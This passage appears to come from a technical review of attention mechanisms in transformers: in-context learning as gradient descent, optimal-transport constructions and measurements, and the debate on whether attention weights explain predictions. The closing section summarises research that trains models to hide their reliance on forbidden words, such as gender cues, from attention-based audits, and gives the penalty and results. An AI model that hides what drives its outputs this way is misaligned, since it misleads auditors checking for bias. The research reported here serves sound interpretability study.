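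Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent but matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to even out the curvature of the loss. For a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit 10 parameters to get this match, so it is less impressive than the match for one layer.

Restoring softmax weakens the match further. A single softmax head could not equal one step of gradient descent, and two heads did much better but still fell slightly short. When the scores are small, each softmax weight is roughly 1/N plus a part that rises with the score, so subtracting one head from another can cancel the constant part. The trained heads did roughly this.

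When each x_i and y_i arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to combine them in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. The researchers could not train this network without softmax in the first layer.

### Solving the two-sided transport problem

Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers*, constructed a transformer with ordinary softmax that solves the full entropic transport problem, in which both row and column totals are fixed. A single attention layer solves the problem with only one of these sets of totals fixed, but this transformer reaches the full solution over many layers.

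There are n sources at points x_i and n targets at points y_j. Each source supplies 1/n and each target demands 1/n, and the cost C_ij is the squared distance between x_i and y_j. The best plan has the form

M_ij = exp((a_i + b_j − C_ij)/τ − 1)

with one number a_i for each source and one number b_j for each target. The dual problem is to find these numbers by minimising

τ Σ_ij M_ij − (1/n) Σ_i a_i − (1/n) Σ_j b_j

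The derivative with respect to a_i is r_i − 1/n, where r_i is the total of row i. Gradient descent therefore lowers a_i when source i sends out more than 1/n and raises a_i when the source sends out less.

One attention head can compute this step for every source at once. For source i, the construction makes the scaled score of each target j equal to log M_ij, and adds an extra token whose score is 0. Softmax then gives the targets a combined weight of r_i/(r_i + 1) and the extra token a weight of 1/(r_i + 1). With a value of −γ for every target and γ/n for the extra token, the head's output is

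−γ (r_i − 1/n)/(r_i + 1)

This is a gradient step on a_i whose size depends on r_i. For example, suppose n = 2, γ = 0.1 and row i sums to 0.8 instead of 0.5. The weights are 0.444 and 0.556, and the output is −0.0167, so a_i falls. A second head does the same for the columns, and the residual connection adds both changes to the stored numbers.

Without the extra token, doubling every entry in a row would leave the weights unchanged, so the head could not detect an error in the row's total. Like an attention sink, the token takes up spare attention weight.

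The extra token is part of what Daneshmand calls an engineered prompt, a special input format for the network that has little in common with rewording a question to a chatbot. Besides x_i and y_i, the other tokens must contain the squared lengths of the points, which are needed for the scores to reproduce squared distances, along with some constants and empty slots for a_i, b_i and the output. For sorting, each token has 11 entries instead of 3.

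Daneshmand proves that, in a transformer with ℓ layers, the attention weights at some layer come within

36 n^(3/2) e^(R/τ) √R / ((1 − κ)√ℓ)

of the exact solution. Here R measures how far the row and column factors start from their correct values, and κ is a number below 1 that describes how quickly Sinkhorn's algorithm converges on the problem. The error is on a logarithmic scale, and measures how far the ratios between the factors are from their correct values. The same weights work for any number of points.

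The bound shrinks only with the square root of the depth, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many layers, whereas Sinkhorn's algorithm needs only a fixed number of extra rounds. The bound also applies only if the depth ℓ is at least 64n³e^(3R/τ)R. For seven points with R = τ = 1, that is about 441,000 layers. The experiments use τ = 0.005, for which the requirement can be vastly larger. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in principle, but not why a network with a realistic number of layers would succeed. A newer version, *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026), gives an informal bound that grows with √n instead of n^(3/2), but still exponentially in 1/τ.

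### Learning to sort

Sorting is a transport problem on a line. If the targets are in increasing order, the optimal plan sends the smallest number to the first target, the next smallest to the second, and so on. Daneshmand's transformer, with the constructed weights and 2,000 layers, turned the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. The same weights also approximately sorted a list of eight numbers.

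Daneshmand then trained a 20-layer transformer, starting from random weights, to sort seven numbers. Its attention weights moved closer to the correct matching from layer to layer, and still approximated it well for lists of eight and nine numbers. The evidence for this is a set of attention maps, without error rates.

The network could have reached zero training loss by copying the targets from its prompt. Each list was a shuffled copy of 1/7, 2/7, …, 1, so the correct output was always the same and was identical to the list of targets. The attention maps are better evidence than the loss, because the correct matching changes with the order of the input. The 2026 version uses different synthetic data, and Daneshmand again reports that a network trained on 7 points gives good approximations for 9.

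Training with a plain prompt gave a much worse matching. This suggests that the extra entries matter, but the plain version also had far smaller weight matrices, 3 by 3 instead of 11 by 11. A fairer control would keep all 11 entries and set the extra ones to zero, which would show whether the network needs their particular contents or just the space.

Transport is also used as a test task for networks without such a construction. *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) trains transformers to write a transport plan as a sequence of tokens and studies how much of the problem's structure they learn.

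D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, connect optimisation steps more directly to Bayesian prediction. In their task, a hidden variable determines which earlier token influences the next one, and the network must estimate from the context how much each position matters. They construct a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. For probability vectors, mirror descent usually multiplies each weight by an exponential and rescales the weights to sum to one, much as softmax does. They prove that this step gives a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal prediction. Transformers trained from scratch closely matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

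### Do language models learn this way?

Researchers trained each of these networks on the same task they then tested it on. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that such results give little evidence about in-context learning in language models, which emerges from predicting ordinary text. Even if some weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent, pretraining may not find them.

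They also point out that at the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, von Oswald's construction requires key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. This objection is weak because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so a change of coordinates could fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

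The order of the examples provides a better test, because ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples and gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in 10 different orders, its predictions varied considerably. A causal mask could make order matter. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that the mask turns the construction into online gradient descent, which processes examples in sequence and may never converge to the best solution. But Shen and colleagues also tried two training methods that depend on order, and in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive.

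They then compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, where the same examples are used to update the model's weights. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different next words. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at classifying news stories, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model inside the network, because the researchers could test only a few guesses about where that model might be.

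*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a study by Dai and colleagues that had reported similarities between in-context learning and gradient descent in real language models. One measure compares how examples in the prompt change each layer's attention output with how fine-tuning changes it. A value of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. On five datasets, a trained model averaged 0.086 and an untrained one 0.088, although an untrained model can't learn in context. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model's result was higher, at 0.22 against 0.15.

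Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it, while fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients that come back from later ones. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17 on average over six datasets, which is still low. They criticise the claim that the model fine-tunes itself, and acknowledge that the claim based on the regression experiments is different.

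More recent theory covers more realistic networks but still mostly concerns what they can represent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by a form of gradient descent that uses a similarity function. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that when a prompt contains a model's earlier answers and their scores, attention can combine the answers in a way that resembles REINFORCE. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

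*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on a result that applies to a general transformer block. Suppose the attention layer passes a vector a to the feed-forward network when the prompt contains only a question, and a + δ when it also contains examples. If W is the feed-forward network's first matrix, then

W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The examples therefore have the same effect on this step as a change to W. But the identity holds for any δ, including one from an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the change reduces any loss. To support the gradient-descent theory, researchers would have to measure these changes in a language model and show that they improve its fit to the examples. The paper leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

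## Measurements of transport in trained models

A network trained to sort or to fit regressions may learn methods that a network trained on ordinary text would not. A few researchers have therefore looked for signs of transport or energy descent in models whose training objective includes neither.

### Clouds of token vectors

Quemy (2026) asked in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* whether the layers of a trained transformer move token vectors as efficiently as possible. Quemy ran text through two open language models, Pythia-160m (12 layers) and Pythia-410m (24 layers), and recorded the vectors at every layer. For most of the analysis, Quemy averaged the vectors for each vocabulary item over all its occurrences. For Pythia-160m and a collection of Wikipedia text, this gave 25,268 points at each layer.

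Each layer turns one cloud of token vectors into another, pairing each token's vector before the layer with its vector after it. Optimal transport between the two clouds is the pairing with the lowest average squared distance. A layer can differ from this optimum both in the average squared distance it moves tokens and in where it sends each one.

If all tokens move by the same amount in the same direction, no other pairing requires less total movement. This common shift makes up much of the movement, so Quemy also subtracted it and compared the remaining, token-specific movement.

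To find the pairing with the lowest transport cost, Quemy drew 4,000 tokens from the cloud before the layer and an independent 4,000 from the cloud after it. Because the two samples contain different tokens, the transport cost would be above zero even if the layer did nothing. Quemy estimated this sampling floor by pairing two samples from the same layer, then subtracted it. Quemy counted a layer as unresolved if the floor was more than 30% of the cost being measured.

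Sampling error is much worse in spaces with many dimensions. It shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n tokens in d dimensions, so halving it takes 2^d times as many tokens. That is 65,536 times as many for d = 16, and impractically many for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160m. Quemy therefore projected the clouds onto 16 directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In Pythia-160m, the projection keeps only 30% of the token-specific movement at the first layer and 65% at the last, so a layer could be optimal in these 16 directions but not in the others.

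As a control, Quemy applied the same procedure to two moves that are optimal by construction, a uniform shift and a uniform expansion. The results show what a perfect layer would score.

### Cheap moves and correct destinations

The efficiency of a layer is the lowest possible transport cost divided by the cost of the layer's actual moves. Quemy could measure the efficiency of token-specific movement at only 4 of the 12 layers in Pythia-160m and 5 of the 24 in Pythia-410m. In most of the middle layers, tokens move too little, relative to the distances between them, for the measurement to work. Treating several layers as one step makes measurement easier, and gives a combined efficiency of 0.97 for layers 4 to 9 of the smaller model and 0.96 for layers 5 to 20 of the larger one.

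All the measurable layers except the last layer of Pythia-160m were as efficient as the control moves, to within the method's precision of 10 to 15%. That layer scored 0.86, where a perfect layer would score 1.00, so it used about 16% more transport than necessary. The gap is barely larger than the stated precision, and Pythia-410m has no such gap.

A transport plan can come close to the minimum mean squared distance and still send tokens to the wrong destinations. Suppose two tokens start at 0.1 and −0.1, and the optimal plan sends them to 10 and −10. Swapping their destinations raises the mean squared distance from 98.01 to 102.01, an increase of only about 4%. Something similar may happen in the first layer of Pythia-160m, where efficiency is at least 0.94 but the destinations match the optimal ones poorly.

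Quemy compared destinations by computing the rank correlation between the 16 components of every token's actual move and those of its optimal move. A value of 1 means the two sets have the same order. Shuffling the pairs gave at most 0.16. The table also gives the median cosine between the actual and optimal moves, and the rank correlation for individual occurrences of tokens instead of averages.

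| Layer | Rank correlation, averaged tokens | Rank correlation, individual occurrences | Median cosine, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.66 |
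| Pythia-410m, layer 6 | 0.59 | – | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 24 | 0.88 | – | 0.95 |

Both models are far from the optimal map at the first layer and close to it at the last. For the layers in between, the result depends on the measure. Layer 6 of Pythia-410m, for example, has a modest rank correlation but an almost perfect median cosine. Rank correlation weights tiny movements as heavily as large ones, and tiny movements are the hardest to measure, so a low value is not clear evidence that a layer departs from the optimal map.

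In the last layer of Pythia-160m, the correlation of 0.89 also describes only about 1% of the transport cost. The common shift accounts for the rest.

Stretching the cloud could also produce good agreement with optimal transport. To check this, Quemy fitted the best linear transport map, which uses only the mean and covariance of each cloud. At the last layer of Pythia-410m, this map explains 90% of the token-specific movement, and the rest is too small to test. At the last layer of Pythia-160m, it explains only 39%, and the rest still agrees with optimal transport, with a correlation of 0.83. The evidence for agreement beyond a linear map is therefore good at only one layer of one model.

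### What training changes

Quemy repeated the comparison on Pythia-160m before and after training, using the same 5,000 documents:

| Layer | Untrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

After 4,000 training steps, the last layer's value was only 0.67, so most of its rise came later. Training evidently does not push the whole network towards optimal transport, since agreement fell at the first layer.

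Part of the rise at the last layer may come from movements that are easier to measure, rather than closer to optimal. Quemy reports that a linear map explains 97% of the untrained layer's movement, and attributes that layer's value of 0.64 to such a map agreeing with optimal transport by construction. But if the movement is that close to an optimal map, an exact measurement should give a value well above 0.64. The change in the kind of movement is clearer, because the trained layer's movements are mostly nonlinear.

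### Whole layers and the attention formula

These measurements do not test the theorem that softmax solves a transport problem exactly, which holds whatever the values of Quemy's correlations. The theorem concerns mass moving from a query to the keys in the same text, whereas Quemy's problem concerns a cloud of tokens moving from one layer to the next, through the feed-forward network as well as attention.

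Averaging also hides much of the information that attention adds from the surrounding text. Quemy acknowledges that averaging raises the agreement. In Pythia-160m, the agreement for individual occurrences is 0.74 at the last layer and 0.21 at the first, compared with 0.89 and 0.41 after averaging.

There is a closer connection to the energy derivations. By a theorem of the mathematician Yann Brenier, an optimal map for squared distances sends each point x to ∇ψ(x), the gradient of a convex function ψ. Such a move is also a gradient step of size 1 on the energy

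E(x) = ½‖x‖² − ψ(x)

The argument used for Hopfield networks shows that the step lowers E by at least half the squared distance moved. The Hopfield energy is the special case in which ψ is a log-sum-exp function. A layer that carried out optimal transport exactly would therefore lower an energy. But that energy depends on the two clouds and could differ from layer to layer, so high agreement is not particular evidence for the energies that theorists derived from softmax. High agreement could also arise in a network without attention, so a recurrent model such as Mamba would be a useful comparison. Quemy leaves open whether the agreement is specific to language models or to transformers.

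### Attention between translated sentences

In the revised version of the paper on transport and sorting, Daneshmand looks directly at attention weights in multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages without a transport objective. The example is the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and its French translation. Daneshmand takes the first-layer vectors of the English and French words and matches them one-to-one, again minimising the total squared distance. The matching pairs words that have the same meaning.

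Daneshmand then averaged the attention weights between the two sentences over all the heads in a layer. The weights are diffuse at layer 1, closer to the matching at layer 6 and closer still at layer 12. Daneshmand reports that transport between word vectors also aligns translations in a test on 1,000 sentences. The paper also reports that a test on 10,000 sentences with Marian, a dedicated translation model, supports the finding about attention.

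Daneshmand's explanation is that successive layers take gradient steps on the transport problem, as in the construction for sorting. A simpler possibility is that later layers give a word and its translation increasingly similar queries and keys. Attention would then approach the correct translation, and therefore also the transport plan, since the two are the same in this case. No layer would need to balance the total attention that different words receive.

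Sentences where the transport plan pairs the wrong words would help separate the two explanations. If attention made the same mistakes, that would support the transport account. A comparison with the one-sided problem, in which each English word chooses a French word independently, would also be useful. The fox sentence is an easy case for one-to-one matching because it has nine words in both languages. A translation that turns two words into one would be harder.

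The theory also gives little reason to expect the construction in this model, because ordinary sentences lack the special prompt entries and 12 layers are far too few for the error bound.

### Symmetry of the query–key matrices

Several energy derivations require the query–key matrix M to be symmetric. *The underlying structures of self-attention* measures this by splitting M into a symmetric part, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Apart from a factor of 2 in the printed formula, which does not fit its stated range, the score is

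(‖S‖² − ‖A‖²)/‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A symmetric matrix scores 1, an antisymmetric one scores −1, and a large random one scores close to 0. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−2, −1), from the earlier example of two tokens whose energy rose, scores −0.6.

Encoders are more symmetric than decoders across language, image and audio models. In 12-layer models tracked through training, the encoder's symmetry rose from near zero, most in the later layers. The decoder's matrices stayed mostly unsymmetric, and those in its middle layers became strongly antisymmetric.

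The training task explains the symmetry of M in encoders. When a model learns to predict token i using token j, the update adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to M. Predicting j using i adds a multiple of x_j x_iᵀ. If the two coefficients are similar, the sum of these terms is nearly symmetric. An encoder can learn from both directions, while a decoder only predicts later tokens from earlier ones. Because this explanation does not involve an energy, symmetry in encoders is only weak evidence for energy descent.

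Encoders seem to benefit from starting with exactly symmetric matrices. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer encoder initialised this way reached the ordinary model's final loss in 27% of the training time, and a 12-layer encoder did so in 80%. On another dataset, the 12-layer encoder gained nothing. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but remained more symmetric than randomly initialised ones.

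The energy derivations need each head's query-key matrix to be symmetric, but the study multiplies a layer's full query and key matrices, which adds up the matrices of all its heads. If one head's matrix were the transpose of another's, their sum would be symmetric even if neither matrix was.

Most of the derivations also require the value–output matrix V to be a multiple of M, which is harder to satisfy than symmetry, and the symmetry study does not measure V. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical layers learn V more freely than their theorem allows, and suggest that this freedom may help a model to find a better path. Some useful heads could not meet the condition, such as one that finds the previous token by its position but copies its identity, because the two jobs would use different parts of the token vector. Researchers could measure the match in each head by flattening V and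 M into vectors and computing the cosine between them.

### Whether the energy falls

Computing the energy directly can show whether a layer that violates these conditions still lowers an energy on real text. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) did this for transformers built with symmetric weights. Its energy has one part that attention lowers and another that the feed-forward step lowers. Both steps change the same vectors, so each can partly undo the decrease the other produces.

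The effect appears in a one-dimensional example where the two parts are y² and (y − 1)², and each round takes a gradient step of size 0.25 on the first and then on the second. One round lowers the total from 13 to 1.625 when y starts at 3, but raises it from its minimum of 0.5 to about 0.53 when y starts at 0.5. The paper proves a similar result for its simplified transformer, in which the energy falls as long as the vectors are far enough from the optimum.

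The researchers then tested 12-layer models on two collections of text labelled by sentiment. Averaged over 200 test examples, the energy fell at every layer in both trained models and models with random weights, which suggests that the descent came from the models' design rather than from training. Dehmamy and colleagues likewise tracked an energy in a model they had designed to lower it.

Nobody appears to have published the same test for an ordinary pretrained language model. A related prediction is that tokens cluster as they pass through the layers. A forum post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, argues from experiments on GPT-2 and other models that the architecture drives tokens together but trained weights counteract this. This seems to conflict with Altafini's report of consensus, but neither finding shows whether an energy falls.

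For a direct test, researchers could compute the energy −φ from each head's own scores and compare its value before and after the layer updates a token, with the other tokens held fixed. Because φ is a convex function of the token's vector, adding random noise to the vector lowers −φ on average, so a fall would mean little unless it was clearly larger than the fall produced by random changes of the same size. The test should also use normalised vectors, so that a change in length alone cannot lower −φ. Even a convincing fall at every layer would not establish a single energy for the whole network.

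## Experiments that alter the attention weights of text classifiers

A word with a large attention weight may have little effect on the model's output, even if the layer's weights exactly solve the transport problem, because that problem doesn't include the value vectors or the later layers. But researchers have often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with the largest weights, and between 2019 and 2021 several groups tested whether this is justified.

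These experiments are now dated, because they mostly used recurrent text classifiers and a few early transformers such as BERT. Today's language models have many layers and heads of attention, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes the weights in one such model as a routing signal, not a direct indicator of the information it used. Recurrent classifiers are still good test cases, because they are where attention weights should be most likely to explain predictions. They usually have a single set of weights just before the output, so everything the model uses must pass through one weighted average.

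### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and gives the word "waste" most of the attention weight. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it reflects what caused the output. Highlighting "waste" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on that word.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If most of the training reviews that mentioned Tuesday happened to be negative, a classifier might rely on the word "Tuesday", and an explanation that highlighted it would be correct but look absurd. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility matters most when someone wants to check a model for bias, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation could convince an auditor that a hiring model ignores gender when it doesn't.

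### Rearranging the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. Attention averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital records and answering questions about news stories. For comparison, they also trained a feedforward encoder that computes each word's vector from that word alone.

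They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Where the table gives a range, it spans the averages for the two classes.

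| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that the two measures agree on a little over two-thirds of the pairs, when chance would give half. They agree more often for the simple encoder because each of its vectors contains information from only one word. With the weights fixed, a word's gradient is therefore its weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. In a BiLSTM, every vector can carry information from the whole text.

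Jain and Wallace then kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. For one negative review, the BiLSTM put much of its weight on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed this probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For this review, adversarial weights that emphasised "was" gave essentially the same prediction.

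The experiments used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference between two sets of weights. This is the average KL divergence of the two sets from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.693, and the adversarial weights often came close to the maximum. Patients with diabetes were an exception, because moving weight away from the few words in their records that strongly indicate the disease did change the prediction.

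Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain how a classifier can make the same prediction after its attention weights are altered. The final layer is linear up to its last step, so its output before that step is the average, weighted by attention, of the outputs it would give for each word's vector alone. Suppose a text has three words, and positive outputs favour a positive verdict. The table gives the probability of a positive verdict before and after reversing the weights.

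| Output for each vector alone | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.985 | 0.646 |

In the first row, the recurrent network has already put the verdict into all three vectors, so the weights hardly affect the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary BiLSTMs often behave this way, with most words' vectors giving nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

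This also limits what the rearrangement experiments show. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. But the vector at "was" may contain information that came from "waste", so "waste" could be the cause under both sets of weights. The experiment shows that the prediction doesn't depend on which position the attention layer takes the information from. To find out which word supplied the information, one has to change the text, as leave-one-out does.

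### Deleting the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the final decision, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. In each test they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the final layer again.

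Deleting the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, but in most cases the classifier's decision stayed the same. This is partly because the text can be redundant. For example, several sentences in a question may each show that it is about sport, so no single one is essential.

They therefore kept deleting weights, largest first, until the decision changed. If the weights ranked the vectors well, a few deletions should be enough. For comparison, they also deleted weights in random order and in order of the gradient, here how fast the model's confidence in its decision rises with each weight.

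Deleting words in order of attention weight often changed the decision with fewer deletions than random order, but with more than deleting them in order of gradient. In all 16 models whose vectors contained context from other words, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where the weight order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, the decision often did not change until a large fraction of the words had been deleted. An explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use even if it is faithful.

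The comparison is a little unfair to attention weights. A gradient can be negative, so it separates evidence for the decision from evidence against it, while a weight is positive in both cases. Deleting a heavily weighted vector that counted against the decision strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that the weights might do better at identifying vectors that push towards any answer, not only the chosen one.

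The encoder made a large difference, as it had in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Decisions changed much sooner when each vector combined only a few neighbouring words. With no encoder, the weights ranked words about as well as the gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the rearrangement experiments treat attention weights as numbers that can be changed freely, although the part of the network that computes them was trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could choose 178 weights freely and had to preserve only one prediction. Its success is hardly surprising and doesn't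 show that any trained model would produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that a second explanation discredits the first, since attention may provide one explanation among several. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternatives do not count against it, and it should be tested by asking people. They accepted, however, that alternatives weaken the claim that attention faithfully describes how the model links its inputs to its output.

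They then ran four tests on BiLSTMs. In one, they retrained the classifier with all the attention weights fixed to be equal, to find out whether it needed attention. In another, they trained the ordinary classifier eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights varied little for film-review sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's success in finding different weights for those patients is less impressive.

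For the third test, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions across the whole dataset while making its own weights different. For each text, its training loss was

(change in prediction) − λ · KL(adversary's weights‖original weights)

where λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and the divergence of the adversary's weights from the originals. The adversary in each row is the most accurate one with a divergence above 0.4.

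| Dataset | Ordinary model | Equal weights | Adversary | Divergence (maximum 0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

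Attention adds almost nothing on the last two datasets, so rearranging the weights there is a poor test of attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both. On the other four, they trained adversaries successfully. They stress that the adversaries' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found text by text, and that the predictions usually drifted as the weights moved further from the original model's. With a larger λ, however, the film-review adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still scored 0.905. At least on that dataset, a single trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights.

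But the adversary is a different model, and two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Each model's attention weights could be faithful to how that model works. The result shows that the weights can't be inferred from the predictions, but it doesn't show that either set of weights is unfaithful.

The remaining test measured whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it average the results using weights from outside the network.

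| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were usually much worse, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Ordinary training therefore puts more weight on words that are informative about the answer, which is good evidence against the view that the weights are arbitrary.

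This result is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because a word can be informative about the answer even if the BiLSTM did not rely on it. The test also puts the adversary at a disadvantage, because the adversary may give high weight to vectors that hold information from other words, and the simple network has no access to that information.

### What survives of the original claim

Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and warned researchers against using attention to find "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing.

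Later work casts some doubt on those results too. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five other measures of importance with one another and with attention. In a BiLSTM, the other measures had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, the averages were only 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention, which the researchers combined across layers. If low agreement with other measures proved a measure unfaithful, at most one of the five could be faithful to DistilBERT.

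Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings of word importance can be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, neither is clearly more important. They therefore reject rank correlation as a test of quality unless the true ranking is known. Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this objection by showing that leave-one-out and gradients agree with each other much more than either agrees with attention. The BiLSTM figures are consistent with this defence, but the DistilBERT figures are not.

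Jain and Wallace's title is therefore too strong. Still, a large weight in a recurrent classifier is not sufficient evidence that the word at that position caused the prediction. Serrano and Smith's deletion experiments support this without relying on rank correlation or adversarial weights.

### Models trained to hide what they use

An adversary that moves its weights as far as possible often ends up highlighting words that nobody would believe. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, set out to train models whose weights would mislead an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

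−λ log(1 − A)

where A is the total weight on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 4.6 when those words have 99% of the weight and 0.01 when they have 1%.

In one task, the model classified the subject of a biography as a physician or a surgeon, and the forbidden words were those that indicate gender. Most surgeons in the data were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened this pattern by removing nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that models would learn to use gender. In another task, the model identified a person's gender, with labels taken from the pronouns in the text. In a third, it judged a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, and every word of the review was forbidden. Accuracies are in percent.

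| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary weight on the words | Accuracy with penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3% | 96.7 | below 0.01% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9% | 97.2 | below 0.001% |
| Gender, no encoder | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2% | 99.2 | 0.8% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8% | 100 | below 0.000001% |
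| Film review, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7% | 61.0 | 0.07% |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0% | 90.6 | below 0.001% |

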